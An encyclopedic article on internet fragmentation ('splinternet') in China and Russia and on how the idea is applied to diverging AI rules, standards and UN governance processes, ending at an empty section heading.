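# The "splinternet" as a warning about fragmented AI governance and standards

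## What internet fragmentation is, and its three kinds

A "splinternet" is an internet divided into parts that connect poorly or not at all, or that offer their users very different things. Engineers and diplomats more often call this "internet fragmentation". Historically, "splinternet" was mostly used in arguments about censorship, national networks and closed platforms. Diplomats, scholars and commentators now also use it to warn about artificial intelligence, because countries are building AI rules, technical standards and supply chains that do not fit together. The warning rests on a comparison with the internet, and researchers disagree about how fragmented the internet itself has become.

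### What makes the internet one network

The internet consists of many thousands of separately owned networks, run by phone companies, universities, cloud firms and governments. They work as a single network because their operators share a few arrangements.

All the networks that make up the internet carry data in packets of the same format, set by the Internet Protocol. Each packet bears the numerical addresses of its source and destination, so a router can forward it without any information about the email or film inside. Addresses on the public internet are unique, so that each packet has only one possible destination. People prefer names to numbers, so the domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as hrw.org into an address. A lookup starts, in principle, at the root, a single short list of the servers responsible for .org, .com, .ru and every other ending. Because there is one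 root, the same name leads to the same place from anywhere. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and packets travel between networks along the routes these announcements create, without anyone directing the whole system.

Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, co-wrote *Internet Fragmentation* for the World Economic Forum (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016). The paper describes the internet's original design aim in two parts. Any device should be able to exchange packets with any other device set up to receive them, and the same action should produce the same result wherever the user is. A network can do well on the first part and still fail on the second.

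### The word "splinternet"

Clyde Wayne Crews, then director of technology studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, coined the word "splinternet" in 2001 for an idea he supported. Legislators were fighting over privacy, spam, gambling and copyright online, and Crews thought these fights would continue as long as everyone shared one network that nobody owned. "One Internet is probably not enough," he wrote. He proposed privately owned "Splinternets", each with ground rules fixed in advance by contract. Banks and hospitals could run one to keep confidential records off the public internet. Other networks could exclude pornography or carry only pornography. A person might use several. Crews believed the hardware for parallel internets could be set up quickly and that the real obstacle was persuading people to join. He also expected critics to call the idea Balkanization.

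The splitting he had in mind was voluntary. In later usage, a government or a company splits the internet and users have no say, which is why the word became a warning. In the law review article *The Splinternet*, Lemley (2021) urged readers to fight for a decentralized internet instead of one controlled by national governments, while conceding that a truly free and independent internet had probably never existed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Dano (2022) reported in *Preparing for the splinternet* that 41 digital rights groups feared a splinternet would hurt people who were organizing against the war or trying to report on it from inside Russia.

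### The 2016 scheme and its hard case

By the mid-2010s, people used "fragmentation" to mean whichever problem concerned them most. Engineers meant rival DNS roots and incompatible standards, businesses meant national laws that blocked transactions, and civil society groups meant censorship. Drake and his co-authors tried to clarify the term by sorting 28 examples of fragmentation by source.

| Kind | Definition, in short | Number | Some of the examples |
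|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Conditions in the infrastructure that keep systems from exchanging packets or working consistently everywhere | 12 | Two incompatible versions of the Internet Protocol; rival DNS roots; blocking of virtual private networks |
| Governmental | Government policies that constrain or prevent certain uses of the internet | 10 | Website blocking; local data storage rules; plans for "national Internet segments" |
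| Commercial | Business practices that do the same | 6 | Walled gardens; geo-blocking |

(The paper's summary announces ten commercial kinds and then lists six. Six is the number that makes 28.)

The paper does not count differences of language and culture as fragmentation, and it does not treat all fragmentation as bad. An office firewall, for example, separates a network from the outside world for good reasons. The paper also includes the view of the economist Eli Noam, who welcomed a future of several linked internets, much as Crews had.

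National firewalls are hard to classify under this scheme. Governments use them to control what people read, so the paper lists website blocking as governmental. But the blocking happens in the network, where equipment stops or falsifies packets. The paper lists the blocking of virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted tunnels that people use to get around censorship, as technical, though the same ministry may order both kinds of blocking and the same machine may carry them out. Drake and colleagues acknowledged that governmental fragmentation may involve the lower layers too.

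Sorting fragmentation by the layer it affects avoids the problem. Fragmentation is technical when a change in the network stops systems from exchanging data reliably, whoever ordered the change, so the Great Firewall of China counts as technical. Regulatory fragmentation comes from national laws that limit what data, services or systems may cross a border, and is a narrower category than the paper's "governmental" fragmentation. Commercial fragmentation comes from company decisions that divide users by region, platform or contract.

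It also distinguishes losing a connection from being restricted in how one may use it. In the first case, two machines try to exchange packets and cannot. In the second, the packets could travel, but a law or a company's terms limit what anyone may do with the connection. The two problems call for different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because in both cases the user sees a page that will not open.

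### Technical fragmentation: China's filters

China filters traffic with devices at or near its border gateways, the points where Chinese networks meet foreign ones, and a single entity manages the block list. When someone in Shanghai types the name of a banned foreign site, their computer sends a DNS lookup to find the site's address. A filtering device matches the name against its list and injects a reply with a false address. The computer, which can't tell the reply is forged, goes to the wrong place. Researchers documented such replies as early as 2002, according to *Mind the IP Gap* (2025), a study of DNS censorship. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes some forged replies contaminating lookup services outside China, including those of Google and Cloudflare, so people elsewhere can receive false addresses too.

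Other devices let the lookup pass and break the connection a moment later. They read the site's name in the opening packets and send a forged "reset", the signal a computer uses to end a connection. Wu (2025), in *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*, stresses that the Great Firewall is made up of many devices of different types. It is also no longer purely national. Freedom House's *China* notes that Henan Province runs its own blocking system in addition to the national filters, which block thousands of domains.

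On an ordinary day, users in China lose connection only to the listed sites. Everything else crosses the border, and China remains part of the global network.

On 20 August 2025, China's firewall, which was built to block selected sites, cut nearly all secure web traffic between China and the rest of the world for about 74 minutes. Starting at 00:34 Beijing time, a device in the firewall sent forged resets to every connection on port 443, the channel that encrypted websites use. Wu's group tested from inside and outside the country and found that connections failed in both directions, while the other common ports they tried, including the one for unencrypted web pages, still worked. Chinese users could not open most foreign sites, and CircleID, an internet infrastructure news site, reported that the break also interrupted Apple and Tesla services that depend on servers abroad. Wu could not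 establish whether anyone intended this. The forged packets matched no known firewall device, so the cause may have been new equipment, or old equipment in a novel or faulty configuration.

### Technical fragmentation: Russia's sovereign internet

Russia's internet was much less centralized from the start. It consists of over 5,000 separate networks, several of which get their addresses directly from the European registry and can change international carriers fairly easily. The Internet Society's *Russia’s ‘Sovereign Internet’ Law* contrasts this with networks in China, which are more constrained. Until recently, Russians could also use many Western platforms, and each provider carried out the state's blocking orders in its own way.

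Russia's "sovereign internet" law, in force since 1 November 2019, centralized control of the country's internet. Its explanatory memorandum cited the "aggressive nature" of American cyber strategy, and its official purpose was to keep the Russian segment running if outsiders cut it off. *Country Focus Report* (Markovski and Trepykhalin, 2021) reviews the Russian texts for ICANN, the organization that coordinates the DNS root. The law requires providers to install state equipment in their networks. It authorizes the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, to monitor traffic and to take over central management when it identifies a threat. It also puts cross-border lines and the exchange points between networks under central control, and establishes a national domain name system. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, judged that these measures "theoretically" allow Russia to isolate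 its network.

The equipment, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU, inspects the contents of packets and can slow, reroute or drop them. Roskomnadzor's head said in August 2023 that it covered all mobile, broadband and cross-border links. According to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025), providers used to block sites from a public list, but with TSPU the regulator can block a site directly, without listing it or telling anyone. The control is far from perfect, since different versions of the equipment coexist, and in 2025 YouTube was blocked in some regions and partly available in others.

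The national DNS is the part that involves the single root. The root servers are outside Russian control, but a Russian system can answer lookups without them, so .ru addresses would still work if the root stopped responding. Users notice nothing as long as the system's answers match everyone else's. But whoever runs it can delete an entry, so that a name that works in Berlin fails in Moscow. Roskomnadzor did this to YouTube in February 2026, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* reports. Another Jamestown analysis, *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*, put the number of domains on the system's blacklist at 368, including Facebook's.

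It is still unknown whether Russia's internet could run on its own. The government planned four isolation drills for 2019 and 2020 and held one. Human Rights Watch counted at least seven by mid-2025, but the authorities published neither the procedures nor the results. The best evidence comes from users during a drill in December 2024, when people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to foreign websites and apps, and most VPNs failed too. Providers said the outage might last a day. Some people could not order a taxi through the app of Yandex, a Russian company, which suggests that domestic services still depended on foreign systems or that the filtering was imprecise.

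Since then the most common form of isolation has been the mobile shutdown, which officials justify as a defence against Ukrainian drones. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reported 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. Some lasted hours and others two or three days, and wired connections often stayed up. The count comes from Amnezia, a VPN provider with an interest in the subject. But FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) also found a sharp rise since 2022 in three other datasets, one of which counts a shutdown only when there is good evidence that a government ordered it. A law adopted in 2026 lets the FSB, the security service, demand shutdowns. According to Statement's *Kremlin tightens grip on the internet*, the final text dropped any requirement of a security threat and freed operators from liability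 to their customers.

During a mobile shutdown, some services continue to work because they are on a government "white list". Unlike a block list, a white list names the services that are allowed and blocks everything else. In mid-2025, Human Rights Watch's interviewees said the equipment could do this but the authorities had not yet tried it. According to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026), the list held more than 900 services by 12 November 2026, including Yandex, the online shop Ozon and the state services portal, and the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said it was close to its technical limit.

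This differs considerably from the sovereign internet of the 2019 law, which was supposed to create a complete Russian network that could survive alone. Under a white list, a small Russian shop that isn't listed becomes unreachable online along with the foreign sites, and The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) describes people falling back on cash and paper maps. As of late 2026, Russia is still connected to the global internet, but its users have permanently lost access to many foreign sites and temporarily lost access to almost everything, region by region and mostly on their phones.

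### Regulatory fragmentation: keeping data at home

A data localization law requires companies to store or process certain data inside the country. The mildest version requires a local copy but allows copies abroad. Stricter laws bar some categories of data, such as health records, from leaving the country at all. Many governments took up the idea after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. These laws leave the network's connections intact but restrict what data companies may send over them.

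That can change when a company refuses to comply. Russia's anti-terrorism laws require messaging services to store users' data in Russia and disclose it to law enforcement on request. The requirement takes effect once the regulator, Roskomnadzor, enters a service in a register of "organizers of information dissemination". Complying is hard for an encrypted messenger such as Signal, whose operator deliberately holds very little data. If a company does not comply, Roskomnadzor can block its service. From August 2024 the authorities blocked Viber, Signal, Discord and others on these grounds. In December they named eleven more services that had to comply, including WhatsApp, and by August 2025 Roskomnadzor was trying to stop calls on WhatsApp. The 2016 laws required six months of storage. The period is now longer, and the Jamestown Foundation expects it to burden small providers most.

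So a rule about where to store files ended with users unable to reach the service at all. The law itself restricted use, and users lost the connection only when the state blocked the service for refusing to comply. The state could do this before the 2019 law brought in new equipment, because individual providers already had to block whatever was on its list. The equipment lets the regulator block services centrally and more uniformly. A country with the same storage law that was unwilling to block services would have to rely on milder penalties such as fines.

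Foreign hosting companies are in a similar position. Since February 2024, those that have not registered with the authorities and accepted Russian law risk a ban, and Roskomnadzor has threatened eight by name, including Amazon Web Services. Banning a host could disrupt far more than banning one messenger, because a single host may serve thousands of unrelated sites from shared addresses.

### Commercial fragmentation: services that stop at a border

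Companies also divide the internet, usually by restricting how people use it without changing the network. A familiar example is geo-blocking. A viewer in Germany can reach the BBC's iPlayer server, but the server identifies the viewer's country from the IP address and blocks the programme. A walled garden separates people by platform, keeping content and contacts inside one company's service. Crews could already point to AOL as an example in 2001. Andrew Sullivan, then head of the Internet Society, predicted in Fortune (2023) that some companies would leave whole jurisdictions to avoid costs or legal liability.

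After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some foreign websites stopped serving Russian users because of sanctions and political pressure. Russians now need VPNs to get around blocks by foreign companies as well as by their own government. Some Russian government sites open only from inside the country, and Human Rights Watch describes users switching between several browsers and VPNs to reach both foreign and domestic sites.

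The certificate companies' withdrawal had a deeper effect. When a browser opens a secure site, it checks a certificate confirming that the site is genuine, and it accepts only certificates from issuers on its built-in list. Most issuers are private firms. After 2022 some of them stopped issuing certificates to Russian sites, a company decision made to comply with government sanctions. Russia's digital ministry then set up its own issuer. Among commonly used browsers, only two Russian ones, Yandex and Atom, accept its certificates. In February 2023 customers of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, began to see requests to install the state certificate when paying online. The defence ministry's website will not open without it.

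Anyone can still send packets to the defence ministry's server, but the site now opens normally in one browser and fails in another. This breaches the second half of the original design aim, that the same action should give the same result everywhere. Installing the certificate creates a separate risk, because whoever controls the issuer can impersonate other sites and decrypt the traffic. Kazakhstan introduced a national certificate in 2015 that gave its government this ability.

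## How the warning passed from the internet to AI

Some people who link AI with the splinternet mean that AI is splitting the internet, for instance because algorithms show each user something different. The IGF's *The Policy Network on AI (PNAI) draft report* (2023) lists such personalization as a concern. Others mean that countries are dividing the governance of AI much as they divided the internet, with each writing rules that fit badly with the rest. This second claim, which is the one examined here, could be true even if the internet stayed whole.

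UN forums discuss internet fragmentation and AI governance at the same meetings but mostly address them in separate texts. In 2024 and 2025, UN members agreed to cooperate against internet fragmentation, but they used different terms when they addressed AI.

### Two networks in one forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments at the summit disagreed about who should govern the internet and created a forum where everyone could keep discussing it. The forum has met every year since 2006. Between meetings, participants work in "policy networks", including one on internet fragmentation and one on AI.

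The fragmentation network started in 2022. The World Economic Forum paper of 2016 had sorted cases by their source, but the network sorts them by where the split appears. The IGF's *Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation* (2025) distinguishes three dimensions:

- **User experience.** People who try to do the same thing online get different content or options. Much of this is useful, such as a site in the reader's own language. The network objects when someone forces the difference on users, or when it keeps them from reaching services or each other.
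- **Technical layer.** Data can no longer travel reliably across the whole internet.
- **Governance and coordination.** The bodies that set internet policy and standards duplicate each other's work, exclude people or fail to coordinate. A government can add to the problem with rules that conflict with what those bodies have agreed.

The governance dimension carries over to AI most easily because it concerns institutions rather than how data travels. A critic who objects that too many uncoordinated bodies are writing AI principles doesn't have to show that any two AI systems fail to work together.

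The IGF network had mixed views on taking on AI. A discussion paper it circulated in August 2025 suggests studying how states are dividing the digital economy, and how this affects access to hardware, data, algorithms and "model weights", the trained parameters of an AI model. The paper also includes a complaint that talk of AI at the IGF was overshadowing censorship and shutdowns, and a warning that the range of topics under "fragmentation" could be paralyzing. In October the network published five draft recommendations in the IGF's *Preserving the open, free, and global Internet* (2025), none of which concerns AI. One is that policymakers should work with engineers to understand how their policies affect the internet. A commenter supported it by citing Italy's anti-piracy system, which had required real-time DNS blocking.

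The IGF's Policy Network on AI began in 2023, after participants at the 2022 IGF in Addis Ababa asked for it. From the start it worked on "interoperability", meaning arrangements that let different national rules work together. Its members compared countries' draft AI regulations and proposed eight steps to bring them closer together. They returned to interoperability in 2024, according to the network's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025).

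The network's definition of interoperability, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance*, has three parts: processes and tools, the activities of the people and organizations involved, and agreed ways to communicate and cooperate. Interoperability on the internet has a plain test, which is whether two machines can exchange packets. The network's definition is so broad that regulators who meet often and share methods could count as interoperable while a company still had to build a different product for each country. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, uses a more demanding definition, mutual recognition and harmonization that let a system operate across jurisdictions. It warns that without interoperability, companies will face incompatible requirements.

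### The Global Digital Compact

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, in September 2024. In article 29(c) they commit to promote timely cooperation to "prevent, identify and address risks" of internet fragmentation, and in the next item they commit to refrain from internet shutdowns. In article 26 they recognize that the internet must be "open, global, interoperable, stable and secure". The compact does not define fragmentation, so members of the IGF network asked whether preventing it means preserving exactly those five qualities.

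The Compact covers AI under a separate objective, in which states undertake to support the interoperability and compatibility of their approaches to AI governance, mainly by sharing good practices. They also call on standards bodies to work together on interoperable AI standards. The IGF Policy Network on AI had welcomed the wording on interoperability in a late draft. States thus promised to help AI rules that had never been a single system fit together, whereas they promised to protect the internet as an existing single network.

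The Compact also called for two new AI bodies, neither of which makes rules. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to publish annual reports summarizing existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and impact. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others compare practices.

### Lillestrøm, June 2025

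Between those two decisions, the IGF met in Lillestrøm, Norway. According to Digital Watch's *AI governance debated at IGF 2025*, a panel there showed AI governance becoming a "crowded yet fragmented space", with overlapping OECD principles, a UNESCO recommendation, the EU's AI Act and various national strategies. Melinda Claybaugh, a policy director at Meta, pointed to disagreements over how to measure AI risks and suggested adapting existing regulation instead of replacing it. Mlindi Mashologu, of South Africa's communications ministry, said no single approach would suit every country. Pilar Rodriguez, a youth coordinator for the IGF in Spain, asked from the audience how AI governance could avoid fragmentation and still respect regional sovereignty. The panel did not answer her question and closed with a general call for global collaboration.

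China's Cyberspace Administration, which regulates and censors the Chinese internet, presented the country's position at a session it hosted on international AI cooperation. Digital Watch's *Global consensus grows on inclusive and cooperative AI governance at IGF 2025* reports that Qi Xiaoxia, a director-general at the agency, said more than 60% of the world's AI patents originate in China and proposed building consensus through multilateral cooperation. Speakers called for coordinated global governance, ideally under the UN, and warned against "siloed regulation and technological protectionism". China has often made the same complaint about American limits on chip exports.

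The US government was moving away from the UN process. In April 2025, at a UN commission in Geneva, it had voted against the resolution preparing the twenty-year review of WSIS (WSIS+20). For months afterwards, other governments did not know whether it would support the review's outcome.

The official messages from Lillestrøm, which the IGF (2025) drew from 262 sessions, treat internet fragmentation and global AI cooperation separately. One message recommends the IGF as a place to discuss internet fragmentation further, given growing "territorialisation" and the normalization of network control. The four messages on global AI cooperation concern human rights, inclusion, local languages and skills, and none mentions fragmentation. The messages are also inconsistent on sovereignty. The fragmentation message lists "sovereignty-based approaches" among the trends of concern, while another says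 a more "sovereign" cloud infrastructure could reduce dependence on a few dominant providers.

### The WSIS+20 resolution

The UN General Assembly adopted the outcome of the WSIS+20 review on 17 December 2025 as resolution 80/173. In paragraph 90 of the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), member states "reaffirm the need to promote international cooperation" against the risks of internet fragmentation. This is slightly weaker than the Compact, in which they committed to promote such cooperation "in a timely manner".

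Paragraphs 84 to 87, on AI, contain no equivalent. In them, states note the Compact's approaches to AI governance, encourage training and access to computing power, note the work to set up the scientific panel and welcome the Global Dialogue. Elsewhere in the resolution, states call for an "interoperable" internet and "interoperable" data governance, but the AI paragraphs do not use that word. They include the Compact's wording on compatible AI governance only by reference, where states "note" its approaches.

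The first full draft, the United Nations' *Zero Draft* of August 2025, was firmer on several points.

| Subject | August draft | December resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented internets | States "reject models of state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures" | The section on internet governance has no such sentence |
| Cooperation against internet fragmentation | States reaffirm the need for it | Same wording |
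| The Compact's approach to AI governance | "Reaffirm" | "Note" |
| AI research and training | The Secretary-General is to set up a research programme and a fellowship for officials | A UN working group is to map existing efforts, address gaps and report to the Global Dialogue |
| The scientific panel on AI | "Welcome" the work to set it up | "Note" that work |

At an online meeting of the IGF fragmentation network in October 2025, William Drake, lead author of the 2016 paper, said that declarations about fragmentation tend to lack concrete actions and that the WSIS+20 draft was another example. He proposed adding a sentence calling for "focused and sustained international dialogue" on the subject at the IGF and elsewhere, but paragraph 90 does not include it. In *Twenty Years On*, Payne and McDonald (2026) conclude that states carried the commitment over from the Compact without significantly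 strengthening it. They suggest this may have been inevitable, since some of the states negotiating the text were themselves fragmenting the internet.

According to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted stronger commitments on AI training and technology transfer. The EU and others wanted to keep the WSIS framework technology-neutral and leave AI to the Compact's processes, and the final text mostly follows their position. The G77 was worried about the divide between countries that have AI and countries that do not. Differing rules in the EU, the US and China are a separate problem, which matters more to companies already selling AI in all three places.

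The review nearly failed, as Wolfgang Kleinwächter, another co-author of the 2016 paper, recounts in CircleID's *WSIS+20*. Final negotiations opened on 9 December, and two days later most of the 127 paragraphs were in brackets, which mark disputed text. The two ambassadors in charge circulated a new version that would pass if nobody objected, but governments challenged 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. Another compromise failed, and the president of the General Assembly settled the final wording overnight. American technology organizations had meanwhile written to the State Department, urging it to keep supporting the IGF. In the end, the United States spoke last and did not ask for a vote.

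The text was adopted by consensus, but the United States, Russia and Iran all dissociated themselves from parts of it, Payne and McDonald report. The United States objected to references to the UN's development goals, gender and climate, and to many other paragraphs. Russia objected to the role given to the UN human rights commissioner, and Iran wanted a strong paragraph on "enhanced cooperation", the WSIS term for a larger governmental role in running the internet. Argentina, Israel, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria also had objections. Kleinwächter mentions no objections to the sentence on fragmentation, perhaps because it requires so little.

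The clearest institutional result was paragraph 99, which made the IGF a permanent UN forum. Until then it had depended on renewals, most recently for ten years in 2015. Russia and some developing countries had wanted a governmental track inside the IGF that could negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the existing model refused, and the compromise is a dialogue among governments in which everyone else also participates. The forum that hosts both policy networks is therefore permanent but still has no power to decide anything about AI rules. Its funding is less secure, because soon after the General Assembly adopted the resolution, the United States withdrew from 66 international organizations, including the UN department that administers the IGF.

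### Geneva and Nairobi

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the annual WSIS Forum. The resolution also put the UN working group's report on AI training and capacity-building on the agenda. In its WSIS+20 submission of September 2025, the IGF Policy Network on AI had offered to help with this work as a hub for training and research. The network mentioned its research on interoperable rules but did not ask states to add anything about fragmented AI governance.

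The IGF meets in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, for the first time as a permanent forum. Its theme is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence". APC (2026), an international network of digital rights groups, says organizers expect more than 9,000 participants from over 165 countries. The official schedule lists 359 sessions (IGF, 2026). APC's plans include discussions of AI from the perspective of developing countries and of how to carry out the WSIS+20 resolution.

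### Who draws the comparison, and what they want

Outside UN negotiations, many people use the vocabulary of internet fragmentation for AI without mentioning the internet. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), by CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, warns that governments, standards bodies and companies are producing AI rules so fast that they are causing "fragmentation and confusion". CEIMIA calls for AI systems that can function together and rules that are consistent across jurisdictions, but doesn't appeal to the internet's history.

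Some people with long careers in internet governance openly compare it with AI governance, and they tend to do so to borrow methods. At the Chinese session in Lillestrøm, Kleinwächter and Jovan Kurbalija, who heads the Diplo Foundation, were among the speakers who wanted to use existing internet governance models to shape AI rules. Kleinwächter goes further in his CircleID article, arguing that the definition of internet governance that states adopted at Tunis is broad enough to cover AI, so there is "no need to reinvent the wheel". He wants UN bodies in New York and Geneva to coordinate the new AI processes with the older internet ones, and companies, engineers and civil society to take part on an equal footing with governments.

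## Where national AI rules, standards and access diverge

National AI rules can differ and still be compatible, as long as a single product can satisfy them all. Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, calls the main approaches "fundamentally incompatible" and concludes that multinationals cannot run one compliance programme for the whole world. Multinationals may need separate compliance programmes, however, and still be able to sell the same product everywhere.

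### One chatbot under three legal systems

Suppose a large American developer wants to offer the same chatbot to the public in the EU, mainland China and the United States. The chatbot answers questions on any subject and also makes images.

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk in itself. Its developer must tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark the chatbot's output in a form that software can detect. As the maker of the underlying model, the developer must also keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must test them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

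The European Parliament and Council changed the timetable in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) sets out the new dates. Chatbots on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, while newer ones had to do so from launch. Most high-risk duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027. They would apply to this chatbot only in uses such as sorting job applications for an employer.

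China's rules mainly govern content. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. Any service able to influence public opinion, which covers practically every public chatbot, must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities, who treat the filing as a condition of launch. Since September 2025, labelling rules have also required providers to display a notice on generated text or in the chat window, and to write their name or code into the metadata of generated files.

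The United States has mostly left such duties to the states. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical incidents. A Texas law that took effect the same day bans AI built to encourage self-harm or crime. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but Fattahi points out that an executive order cannot override a state law by itself.

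| Duty | EU | China | United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users they face an AI | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, by a visible label | Some states, in some settings | Shared |
| Put machine-readable marks in output | Text, images, audio and video | Metadata in generated files | California: images, audio and video | Divergent |
| Document the model | Technical file, copyright policy, training-data summary | Security assessment | California: safety framework and model reports | Divergent |
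| Get clearance before launch | No | Yes, by filing | No | Divergent |
| Limit political content | No | Yes | Not for the public; federal agencies must buy neutral models | Divergent for the public, incompatible for sales to agencies |
| Store personal data locally | No, but transfers abroad need safeguards | Yes, for large services | No general rule | Divergent |

In practice the developer needs two versions, one for China and one for everywhere else, though the law on consumer chatbots doesn't strictly require this. No American or European AI rule forbids a chatbot from avoiding the subject of Tiananmen Square, so a single censored product could be legal in all three places if it stored Chinese users' data in China. Developers would build a second version because few customers outside China want a censored one. The conflict becomes a legal one if the developer also sells to the US government,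 because a July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

The EU and the United States can share one version of an AI product, as Anthropic showed in August 2026. The company had signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that it now embeds a statistical pattern in the text its new Claude models write, "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". Anthropic cannot reliably limit the change to Europe, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. An American press officer who uses Claude only to tidy up a human draft may therefore send out a press release with an AI watermark because of a European law.

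Fattahi expected fragmented rules to push developers towards separate models for each jurisdiction. Here the opposite happened, though a watermark that readers cannot see is a small burden on a company. A requirement that made the product noticeably worse would give developers a stronger reason to separate European users from the rest.

### Standards in Europe, China and the ISO

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but it leaves much of the detail, including how accurate and how secure, to standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write them. A joint committee drafts each text and national members vote on it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. A listed text is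 called a "harmonised standard" and gives developers who follow it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Developers may ignore the standard, but then they have to show compliance some other way.

The standards are late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC began letting drafts skip the final vote if members had already backed them at the earlier enquiry stage, a step that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional and temporary measure". The quality management standard, EN 18286, was approved in June 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The cybersecurity standard reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026, and the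 catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its publication date. These standards are for high-risk systems, so they don't help the chatbot's developer much. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a code of practice instead.

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023. Organizations can be certified under it as having orderly procedures for developing and using AI, but they largely set their own objectives. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the European standard EN 18286 means compliance with the whole EU AI Act. An ISO certificate therefore brings no presumption of conformity in Europe.

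China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a voluntary national standard in 2024, but a company launching a chatbot there has to deal with domestic standards. A mandatory one sets the format of AI labels. Under a 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, which later became the basis of a national standard, developers preparing for the security assessment compile at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. They then test it on a random sample of at least 300 from each set. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

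A shared standard could spare a company from keeping three sets of internal procedures, and regulators who trusted one another's laboratories could accept the same test results. But a shared standard couldn't replace China's filing requirement, because the Chinese government decides for itself which questions a chatbot should refuse.

### What "safety" means in each place

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the EU, the United States and China differ not only in their procedures but also in what they mean by the same words, and that an agreement on "AI safety" may therefore hide the fact that they are not talking about the same thing.

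Their evidence comes from official texts of 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 terms through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. They then scored each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always do. Guo and Zhang built a network from the pairs and identified the terms with the best-connected neighbours, on the theory that these terms show how each government exercises control.

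| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term most closely tied to "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment | Generated content, labelling |

(The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security.)

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb public order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and say technical adjustments cannot overcome it.

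The European result is the best supported, since "health" occurs 83 times in the EU texts. The American result has very little evidence behind it. "Employment" occurs 16 times in the US texts and falls in 240 windows, or 15 per occurrence. "Robustness" falls in only 15 windows, so it occurs once, as does the second-ranked word, "reliability". The claim that American policy equates safety with engineering performance therefore depends heavily on one mention of each word. In addition, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, partway through the period.

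Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may not match enforcement, that the vocabulary may change and that they left out every other country. Their larger conclusion also fits badly with the labelling rules, because the same image file can carry both China's and the EU's marks even if the two want AI content labelled for quite different reasons.

### Chips, software and agent protocols

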